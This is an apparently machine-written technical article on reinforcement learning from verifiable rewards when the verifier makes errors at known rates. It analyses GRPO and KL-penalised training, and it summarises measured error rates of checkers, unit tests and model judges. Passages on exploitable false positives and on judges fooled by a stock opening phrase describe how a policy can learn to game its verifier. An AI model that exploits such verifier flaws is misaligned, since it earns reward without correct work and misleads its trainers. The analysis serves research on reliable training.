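# Reinforcement learning with verifiers of known false-positive and false-negative rates

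## What does it mean to treat a verifier as a noisy channel?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes an answer, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects it, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a reference answer. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. When neither method is suitable, a second language model can judge the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term to Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

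Verifiers make mistakes. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", and a test suite may accept a program that breaks on an input the tests don't cover. One way to reason about these mistakes is to treat the verifier as a noisy channel, which in information theory is anything that transmits a symbol and sometimes alters it. Here the input is whether a response is correct, and the output is the verifier's verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the verifier this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, with one error rate for accepting wrong responses and another for rejecting correct ones.

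### One step of training

Reinforcement learning calls the model under training a policy. For a prompt x, the policy π_θ assigns a probability to every possible response y, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide an RLVR step into four stages. The policy samples a group of G responses to the same prompt. The verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage A, which measures how well the response did compared with the rest of its group. Then the parameters move:

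Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

The gradient ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the direction that raises the probability of response yᵢ fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and η sets the step size. This is a policy-gradient method. If we replace the advantages with the raw rewards, the sum points, on average, in the direction that increases expected reward fastest, and we can compute it without differentiating the verifier.

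Raw rewards make for a jumpy estimate, so algorithms subtract a baseline. A baseline that does not depend on the individual response leaves the average update alone: probabilities sum to one, so the policy cannot raise them all at once, and the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the usual choice in RLVR, takes the group's mean reward as its baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, subtracts the mean and skips the division. (The group mean includes the response's own reward. In Dr. GRPO this shrinks the average update by a factor of (G − 1)/G without turning it.)

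Suppose a group has four responses, of which A and B are correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects B. The verdicts have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Response | Correct? | Verdict | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +1 |
| B | yes | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | +1 |
| C | no | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −1 |
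| D | no | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −1 |

One mistake changes all four rows. Training now pushes the policy away from B, a correct response, as strongly as from C and D, and it reinforces A too strongly.

If the verifier had also rejected A, every advantage would have been zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose rewards are all equal adds nothing to the gradient, however many of its responses were wrong. This happened in *TinyV*, where Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on hard mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. Early in training, a rule-based checker found no correct response for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% when language models re-marked the same responses.

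Dividing by the standard deviation also affects which prompts count most. In a group of four responses, GRPO gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only one accepted, and 1 if two are accepted. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. Dropping the division removes this bias but gives less weight to hard prompts with a few correct answers, which may be the ones the policy can learn most from.

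Most implementations also restrain the policy with clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability. The KL penalty subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a frozen reference policy, normally the model before training. That divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference policy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) omits the penalty by setting β to 0.

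### Two rates and a table

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody observes r* during training. The policy trains on the verdict r̃ instead. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, write the relation between the two as a pair of coin flips, one for each value of r*:

| | Verifier accepts (r̃ = 1) | Verifier rejects (r̃ = 0) |
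|---|---|---|
| Correct response (r* = 1) | 1 − ρ⁻ | ρ⁻, the false-negative rate |
| Wrong response (r* = 0) | ρ⁺, the false-positive rate | 1 − ρ⁺ |

Each row sums to one. The difference between the two entries in the "accepts" column is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, known in the statistics of diagnostic tests as Youden's index. It measures how much more often the verifier accepts a correct response than a wrong one, and Rad and colleagues interpret it as the verifier's net power to discriminate. The verifier is perfect when J = 1. At J = 0 it accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below zero it accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

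If a verifier with a false-positive rate ρ⁺ of 0.1 and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ of 0.2 scores 1,000 responses, 300 of them correct, it accepts 240 of the correct responses and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, for a total of 310. The pass rate μ is therefore 31%, close to the true accuracy p of 30%. The training reward would make the verifier look nearly flawless, although 130 of its verdicts are wrong.

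Someone who knows the two rates can use μ = ρ⁺ + Jp to work back from the number of accepted responses to the number of correct ones. If every response had been wrong, the verifier would have accepted 100. It accepted 210 more than that, and dividing 210 by J = 0.7 gives the 300 correct responses. The calculation works unless J = 0, but it does not identify which responses are correct. With a finite sample, it becomes less reliable as J approaches zero, because dividing by J magnifies any sampling error in the count.

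Now suppose the policy improves until 900 of the 1,000 responses are correct, while the verifier's error rates, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, stay the same. The verifier accepts 720 correct responses and 10 wrong ones. The share of accepted responses that are correct rises from 77% to 99%, and the share of rejected responses that are correct rises from 9% to two thirds. Published studies sometimes report these shares and sometimes report ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, and confusing the two can make an error rate wrong by a factor of several.

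### What the channel assumes

The two-by-two table completely describes the verifier only if its errors are what the literature on noisy labels calls class-conditional noise. This means that for every prompt x and every response y, the verifier accepts y with probability 1 − ρ⁻ if y is correct and ρ⁺ if y is wrong. For a given correctness, length, format, language, topic and difficulty don't change this probability. El Mansouri and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure, which draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 without looking at the prompt or the response, then accepts a correct response if the number is at most 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one if it is at most ρ⁺.

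Most verifiers are not random in this way. A rule-based checker returns the same verdict every time it meets the same response. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the checker rejected the model's answer of 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The false-negative rate of such a checker depends on the policy as much as on the checker, because it is the share of the policy's correct responses written in forms the checker doesn't recognize. If a fifth of the policy's correct answers are in degrees, and the checker wrongly rejects only those, then ρ⁻ is 0.2. If the policy switches to radians, ρ⁻ falls to zero even though the checker hasn't changed.

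*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, once we know whether the response is correct, the error is independent of both prompt and response. It is systematic if it is a function of them, as when a verifier accepts any response that contains a particular keyword, or any number close enough to the right one. Systematic errors follow a pattern, so training can teach a policy to provoke them or steer clear of them. Random errors offer no such pattern. A systematic false positive that the policy can learn to produce is an exploitable false positive.

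A milder departure from the assumption, between fully random and fully exploitable errors, is that the rates differ from prompt to prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues allow for this in their theory, though their experiments use a single pair of rates. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own ρ⁺, ρ⁻ and J. But an average J may then hide prompts on which J is negative. For example, if a prompt's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts the ones that share the key's mistake, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J equals −ρ⁺. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

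The errors within a group may also not be independent. The survey reports an audit in which checker failures across eight responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no tendency to fail together and 1 means that the checker fails on all eight or on none. Some of that correlation may come from the difficulty the eight responses share.

### Error rates of verifiers in use

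Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. To build a test set, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets against the reference answers, and they checked its marking against human judgments. Three widely used rule-based checkers rejected 5% to 22% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. On general-science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

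The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was 0.98 or higher throughout. Precision alone does not determine ρ⁺, which also depends on how many of the responses are correct. One checker had a precision of 0.988 on the hardest mathematics dataset and accepted 87.7% of correct answers. Its ρ⁺ would be about 1% if half the responses were correct, and nearly 10% if nine in ten were.

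The best-known figure on false negatives, from *TinyV*, also needs careful reading. Xu, Li and colleagues had two language models re-mark 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and the two models agreed that 38.5% were correct. The abstract presents this as a share of all model-generated responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. Calculating ρ⁻ would also require the number of correct responses that the checker accepted. The study is more informative about why the checker rejected correct responses. The most common cause was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

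A verifier's error rates also depend heavily on its settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also produced an unexpected kind of false positive, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

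Unit tests err in the other direction. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured the public tests of three programming benchmarks on the output of two models. A correct program passes these tests by construction, so ρ⁻ is zero, but 9% to 18% of wrong programs also pass. On TACO, the hardest of the three, correct programs were so rare that about 65% of the programs that passed were wrong.

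Model judges are biased towards accepting answers, some of them strongly. When the same two models checked their own solutions to olympiad problems for errors, they missed 88% to 91% of the wrong solutions. The published shares imply that they rejected less than 1% of the correct ones (ρ⁻), and together these error rates give a J of about 0.1. The survey quotes a direct comparison from Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and a rule-based checker accepted none.

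| Verifier and task | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Cai and colleagues, via Gupta and Joshi |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | Cai and colleagues, via Gupta and Joshi |
| Public unit tests, three code benchmarks | 9–18% | 0% | 0.82–0.91 | Xu, He and colleagues |
| Model checking its own work, OlympiadBench | 88–91% | under 1% | about 0.1 | Xu, He and colleagues |
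| AceMath-7B-RM, school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | El Mansouri and colleagues |

The last three rows are reward models, which score a response and count as verifiers once someone sets a threshold on the score. AceMath-7B-RM breaks the pattern for models, since it rejects two in five correct answers and accepts almost no wrong ones. However, the experimenters made the wrong answers for this test by changing a number in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Not all judges are as lax as the one on MATH-500. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports 95.24% agreement for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on a benchmark for verifiers, though this figure doesn't separate false positives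 from false negatives. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family. They mention repair tests written by language models, 61.9% of which were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Calibrating a judge only on honest attempts can also make it look more accurate than it is, because those attempts would not reveal how often it accepts responses that contain no answer. The survey cites experiments in which Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as a full response 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

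### Correct in what sense?

All of these rates depend on how r* is defined. In most RLVR work, "correct" means that the final answer is right. If "correct" also requires valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note.

If 50 of the 300 right answers among the earlier 1,000 responses rest on bad reasoning, and the verifier accepts 40 of those 50, the error rates depend on whether correctness requires sound reasoning. Under that stricter standard, the verifier accepts 200 of 250 correct responses and 110 of 750 wrong ones. The false-negative rate is still 0.2, but ρ⁺ rises from 10% to 14.7%, even though the verifier's verdicts are the same. The class-conditional assumption also fails, because the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong responses that have right answers and 10% of the other wrong responses. Whether a verifier fits the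 channel model therefore depends partly on what its designers wanted it to check. Even formal proof checkers have this problem. The checker for the proof language Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the intended problem.

Even with all of that settled and the two rates known, it is unclear whether the policy that scores best on the verifier's verdicts is also the one that is most often correct, or whether the noise changes which policy is optimal. If the verdicts distort the gradient, the rates may contain enough information to correct it, much as they did to recover the 300 from the 310. But measuring the rates seems to require knowing which answers are correct, which is the knowledge the verifier was meant to replace. The rates may also change during training, since the policy keeps changing what it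 writes.

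## When does training on uncorrected verdicts keep the true optimum?

If both error rates are constant and J is positive, the policy with the highest average verdict is also the policy that is most often correct, even without correcting the verdicts. The proof assumes that training maximizes the average verdict and runs until it reaches the optimum. Real training usually adds a KL penalty, includes prompts on which the verifier's error rates differ, and stops when the budget runs out.

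### The ranking argument

The acceptance rate of correct responses, 1 − ρ⁻, equals ρ⁺ + J. Since r* is either 0 or 1, one formula gives the average verdict for correct and wrong responses alike:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + J r*

Averaging over everything a policy writes replaces r* with the policy's accuracy p and gives μ = ρ⁺ + Jp, the formula that recovered 300 correct responses from 310 accepted ones. To compare two policies, A and B, we subtract one pass rate from the other, and the offset ρ⁺ cancels:

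μ_A − μ_B = J (p_A − p_B)

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a policy that is right 60% of the time has a pass rate of 52%, and one that is right 50% of the time has a pass rate of 45%. The noise shrinks the gap from ten points to seven, but the better policy still has the higher pass rate. The same holds for any two policies of different accuracy, so the most accurate policy the model can represent also has the highest pass rate, even when the model is too small to represent a perfect one.

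When J = 0, every policy has the same pass rate, ρ⁺, so training cannot distinguish better policies from worse ones. When J is negative, better policies pass less often. If ρ⁺ is 0.6 and ρ⁻ is 0.5, the better of the same two policies passes 54% of the time and the worse passes 55%, so training favours the worse one. Rad and colleagues note that swapping "accept" and "reject" turns J into −J, so a verifier with negative J is still useful to anyone who knows that J is negative.

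El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the average Dr. GRPO gradient behaves in the same way. Under noise, it is J times the gradient under a perfect verifier, so the average update is shorter but points in the same direction. Its random error doesn't shrink with it. The number of samples needed to tell the 60% policy from the 50% one by their verdicts grows with 1/J², so J = 0.7 requires about twice as many as a perfect verifier.

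All of this holds only if ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the same for both policies. If one policy writes its answers in a format the checker can't read, the offsets no longer cancel, and a positive J for each policy does not guarantee that the policies are ranked correctly.

### A KL penalty moves the optimum

Under a KL penalty, the offset ρ⁺ still makes no difference, but J now matters because the noise shrinks the reward without shrinking the penalty.

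We can work out the effect exactly for a single prompt. Let R(x, y) be the average reward that response y earns. The best policy is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take any other policy q. Its score on the penalized objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ π), an identity that appears in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is never negative, so q does best by matching π. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning between 2005 and 2010, which researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered.

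Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, applies the formula to a reward of 0 or 1. A perfect verifier gives each correct response a weight of exp(1/β) and each wrong one a weight of 1, so it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). A noisy verifier gives the correct ones exp((ρ⁺ + J)/β) and the wrong ones exp(ρ⁺/β). The shared factor exp(ρ⁺/β) drops out, which leaves

p/(1 − p) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp(J/β)

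Suppose the reference policy is right 20% of the time, so its odds are 0.25, and β is 0.5. A perfect verifier multiplies those odds by exp(2), about 7.4, and the optimal policy is right 65% of the time. At J = 0.5 the multiplier is exp(1), about 2.7, and the optimal policy is right 40% of the time, so more training can't raise accuracy above that.

| J | Optimal accuracy, β = 0.5 | Optimal accuracy, β = 0.05 |
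|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | above 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

How much noise lowers the optimum depends on the ratio of the verifier's discriminating power, J, to the penalty, β. Halving J barely lowers the optimum when β is small, but every bit of noise lowers it when β is large. In both cases, noise doesn't change which correct responses the policy prefers, because it multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor.

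The remedy is to multiply β by J. The objective then becomes ρ⁺ + J(p − β KL), which is the clean objective multiplied by J, plus a constant, and it has the same optimum. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 brings the accuracy back to 65%. Dividing the verdicts by J and leaving β alone would do equally well. Either way, the trainer needs to know J but not ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ separately. (If J is negative, no positive β works, and the trainer has to swap the verdicts first.)

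Some training recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Zhang shows that if each phase of training reaches its optimum, m replacements have the same effect as dividing β by m + 1. By the same reasoning, training with a noisy verifier (J = 0.5) takes two phases to reach the accuracy that training with a perfect verifier reaches in one.

The formula can also be read as Bayes' rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the reference policy as a prior and exp(R/β) as the strength of the evidence for each response. On this reading, noise weakens the evidence. According to the same paper, GRPO and similar algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate the KL-regularized objective. One important difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the reward relative to the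 KL penalty.

### When J differs between prompts

Averaged over many prompts, the pass rate is the mean of ρ⁺(x) + J(x)p(x). The offsets ρ⁺(x) still don't affect which policy is best if they depend only on the prompt, but accuracy on each prompt is now weighted by that prompt's J. A policy that is best on every prompt remains best under any positive weights. The weights can change the optimum when the policy has to trade accuracy on one prompt for accuracy on another, as it does whenever prompts share a model's parameters.

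Suppose an update gains one point of accuracy on a prompt with J = 0.9 and loses two points on a prompt with J = 0.3. The verifier records a gain of 0.9 and a loss of 0.6, so the update looks good even though it lowers total accuracy by one point. Checking the sign of J would not reveal the problem, because J is positive on both prompts.

The weights are unlikely to be equal in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If its false-positive rate were zero throughout, J would be 0.51 on the hard problems and 0.99 on the easy ones, so a point gained on a hard problem would count for about half as much as one gained on an easy problem. Training would then favour the easy problems, where the policy needs the least improvement.

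A KL penalty makes this worse, because no single β suits all prompts. Suppose the reference accuracy is 0.2 on both of the prompts above and β is 0.5. A perfect verifier would give an optimal accuracy of 0.65 on each. With the noisy verifier, even if the prompts don't conflict, the optimum is 0.60 where J is 0.9 and 0.31 where J is 0.3. Multiplying β by the average J of 0.6 doesn't help much, since the two accuracies become 0.83 and 0.40. Restoring the clean optimum requires a separate penalty coefficient, J(x)β, for each prompt.

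### How noise slows GRPO down

If there is no KL penalty and the verifier's error rates are the same everywhere, training on uncorrected verdicts keeps the true optimum, but the policy still has to reach it. Rad and colleagues derive how quickly GRPO does so, using a mean-field approximation that replaces each random update with its average and treats training as continuous.

In this approximation, the mean that GRPO subtracts is the pass rate μ, and the standard deviation it divides by is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). A correct response has an average verdict of ρ⁺ + J. Subtracting μ = ρ⁺ + Jp leaves J(1 − p), so its average advantage is J(1 − p)/σ. For a wrong response the average is −Jp/σ. The gap between the two is

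advantage gap = J/σ

In the simplest case, one adjustable number, the logit, controls the probability of a correct answer. An average update then moves the logit by η · p(1 − p) · J/σ. A small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives the speed of learning:

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here t counts updates. (The original equation tracks the share of wrong responses, so it has the opposite sign.) Everything on the right other than J is positive, so the sign of J determines how accuracy changes. Accuracy climbs towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts at random, because each update uses a finite group of samples. A policy that starts with an accuracy of exactly 0 stays there whatever J is, because it never produces a correct response to reinforce.

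The full model has several correct approaches to a problem and several wrong ones. The factor J/σ appears in the equation for every approach, so for any positive J the policy follows the same path and only its speed changes. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate". Even with a perfect verifier, the policy ends up using only the correct approach that was most likely at the start. To a first approximation, clipping doesn't change these results if the steps are small.

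Rad and colleagues suggest that noise slows learning by a factor of 1/J, so that J = 0.5 would need about twice as many updates. In their own equation, however, the slowdown also depends on the accuracy p. Noise multiplies the speed of learning by Jσ*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards and σ* = √(p(1 − p)) is what it would be under a perfect verifier. With ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ = 0.25, which gives J = 0.5, learning takes exactly twice as long at an accuracy of 50%, but about four times as long at 5%.

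El Mansouri and colleagues find the same factor, Jσ*/σ, when they compare GRPO's noisy gradient with its clean one. Because this factor depends on p, noise changes how GRPO weights prompts even when every prompt has the same error rates. With a perfect verifier, GRPO gives a prompt at 5% accuracy 2.3 times the weight of one at 50%. At ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Noise therefore reduces GRPO's bias towards very hard and very easy prompts.

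### Equal J, unequal speed

Two verifiers with the same J give the same ranking of policies and, under Dr. GRPO, the same average gradient. Under GRPO they can train a policy at very different speeds, because σ depends on which kind of error the verifier makes. El Mansouri and colleagues split the variance of the verdicts into three parts:

σ² = J²p(1 − p) + pρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)

The first part comes from real differences in correctness. The others are noise from false negatives, which occur only on correct responses, and false positives, which occur only on wrong ones. When most responses are wrong, false positives have far more opportunities to occur.

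Take a policy with an accuracy of 5% and a verifier with J = 0.7. If all of the verifier's errors are false positives, σ is 0.47 and the advantage gap J/σ is about 1.5. If they are all false negatives, σ is 0.18 and the gap is about 3.8, not far below the 4.6 of a perfect verifier. At an accuracy of 95% the two figures trade places. Solving the equation for the whole climb gives these times, in units of 1/η:

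| Verifier | From 5% to 50% | From 50% to 95% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| J = 0.7, false negatives only | 10.3 | 17.2 | 27.5 |
| J = 0.7, false positives only | 17.2 | 10.3 | 27.5 |

Over the whole climb, the two kinds of error cost the same. False positives cause most of their delay early, and false negatives late.

This difference in speed matters a great deal if training stops partway. Suppose the budget is 8.3/η updates, enough for a perfect verifier to bring the policy from 5% to 50% accuracy. With false negatives only, the policy reaches about 32%. With false positives only, it reaches about 10%. All three runs would converge to an accuracy of 1 with more training, but someone who looked only at the final checkpoints would conclude that noise lowers the accuracy a policy can attain, and that false positives lower it much more than false negatives do.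 The equation describes one prompt with one logit, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't forecast a language model's accuracy.

Near the end of training the advantage lies with the verifier that makes no false negatives. Rad and colleagues find that the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t if the verifier makes any false negatives:

1 − p ≈ √(ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)) / (ηJt)

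If it makes none, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/t²:

1 − p ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²)

Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many updates in the first case and about three times as many in the second. This difference again comes from σ. When nearly every response is correct and the verifier never rejects a correct one, almost all verdicts are 1, so σ approaches zero and dividing by σ in GRPO magnifies the few rejections. False negatives prevent this magnification by keeping σ from shrinking.

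In the experiments by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, the policy started at about 13% accuracy and finished higher with false negatives than with false positives. They connect this result to the late-time formulas, but those formulas imply the opposite. The early advantage of false negatives is a better explanation, so the result may not hold for policies that start out strong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) swaps the two rates at equal J and also warns that the differences it observes don't establish a general preference for one kind of error.

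### Why longer training may not close the gap

The analysis by El Mansouri and colleagues seems to contradict "rate, not fate". In it, a policy trained on noisy rewards converges to a strictly lower accuracy than one trained on clean rewards, however long training lasts.

Their starting point is an analysis of GRPO without noise by Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. It treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the new policy maximizes GRPO's normalized reward minus the KL penalty exactly, with the mean and standard deviation taken from the previous round's policy. With noise, the accuracy after round k satisfies

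p_k/(1 − p_k) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp(J/(βσ_{k−1}))

This is the earlier formula for the KL-shifted optimum, with GRPO's advantage gap J/σ in place of J. (The published version also adds a small constant inside the square root in σ to prevent division by zero.) When J is positive, the exponential is greater than 1, so each round leaves the policy more accurate than the reference. But J/σ is smaller than 1/σ*, the gap with a perfect verifier, because the noise terms in the variance formula make σ larger than Jσ*. Verifier noise therefore lowers the accuracy after every round and at the fixed point, where further rounds no longer change the accuracy.

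How much lower depends on the type of error. The table shows the fixed point for a reference accuracy of 0.2 and β = 0.5, next to the optimum for plain expected reward.

| Verifier | Plain expected reward | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.65 | almost 1 |
| ρ⁺ = 0.25, ρ⁻ = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| ρ⁺ = 0, ρ⁻ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| ρ⁺ = 0.5, ρ⁻ = 0 | 0.40 | almost 1 |

All three noisy verifiers have J = 0.5 and are equivalent under plain expected reward, but not under GRPO. Without false negatives, σ shrinks as accuracy rises, so the normalized reward outweighs the penalty and the policy ends up so close to the clean fixed point that the difference doesn't matter in practice. With false negatives, σ stays large and the policy stops at an accuracy of about two thirds. In this example, false positives therefore have almost no effect on the weak policy's final accuracy, although they slowed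 its training the most. This result applies to random errors and does not cover false positives that a policy can learn to produce.

The KL penalty explains why the two analyses disagree. Rad and colleagues derive their main result with β = 0, so no penalty keeps the policy near the reference, and any positive J eventually brings its accuracy to 1. El Mansouri and colleagues hold β fixed above zero, so the policy stops where the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens only the reward, which leaves the policy closer to the reference. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results in the same way, and add that longer training does not necessarily close the gap when there is a penalty.

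Rad and colleagues also analyse their equation with a KL penalty, and their results match this account's predictions. Accuracy settles at a single stable point, which is above the reference accuracy if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and below it if J is negative. For positive J, this point approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The penalty also prevents a misleading verifier from driving accuracy all the way to 0.

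The two balance points don't agree numerically, however. The reward term in the equation comes from ordinary gradient steps on the logits, while the KL term comes from natural-gradient steps, which rescale the update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. As a result, the reward term has an extra factor of p(1 − p) that the penalty lacks. If both terms use the same kind of step, they balance when

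log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] = J/(βσ)

which is exactly the fixed point that El Mansouri and colleagues found.

For GRPO, multiplying β by J only partly restores the clean fixed point. In the example with ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ = 0.25, it raises the fixed point from 0.65 to 0.96, most of the way to the clean value. The remaining gap arises because GRPO divides by σ, whereas with a perfect verifier it would divide by σ*. This mismatch depends on ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ separately and changes as the policy improves, so no constant adjustment to β can remove it.

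## How much does random verifier noise cost in practice?

To measure how much random errors reduce performance, researchers take an accurate verifier, flip its verdicts at chosen rates, and train on the flipped verdicts without correcting them. They then score the trained policy with the original verifier. When J is positive, the reported drops in score range from less than a point to complete collapse, so J alone does not determine the size of the drop.

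### Python code, from J = 1 to J = −0.1

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They used GRPO with clipping, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. To add noise, they flipped verdicts at random, independently for each response. They ran every setting for 1,410 updates with five random seeds. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

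| J | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Change implied by the speed equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | +8.0 (fitted) |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | +3.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.4 |

As the theory predicts, the direction of learning changes at J = 0.

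The last column comes from solving the mean-field equation for dp/dt, with the learning rate η chosen to reproduce the clean run. The calculation is crude because it treats every problem as one that the model solves 12.8% of the time. It still comes close to the results of both runs at J = 0.3, including the larger loss from false positives, but it understates the gain at J = 0.7.

It fails completely at J = −0.1. Learning in the wrong direction should be at least ten times slower there than clean learning, but the policy lost more than the clean run gained. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A deteriorating policy may write responses that exceed the length limit, and their training software gives these a reward of zero. That would add systematic false negatives and push J further below zero.

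The runs with positive J show that noise slows learning. Because all of them were still improving when training stopped, they can't show whether noise also lowers the accuracy the policy would eventually reach, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

### Flipping whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much smaller losses in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, an older policy-gradient method that uses a second network, the critic, to learn to predict the reward and provide a baseline. They sampled four responses per question and used no KL penalty. To add noise, they selected questions at random and reversed all four verdicts for each one.

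Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean verdicts. With verdicts flipped on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), it peaked at 72.02%. With verdicts flipped on 50% (J = 0), training collapsed. On two harder tests, the run with 20% flipped peaked higher than the clean run, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the larger fluctuations on those tests.

Most of the 71-point gain didn't require a verifier, so comparing the 3.8-point loss with the whole gain understates the effect of noise. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked its answers. It peaked at 70.21%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to give an answer. Training with clean verdicts scored 5.6 points higher than that peak, and training with verdicts flipped on 40% of questions scored 1.8 points higher. By this measure,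 the noise removed about two thirds of what checking the answers had added.

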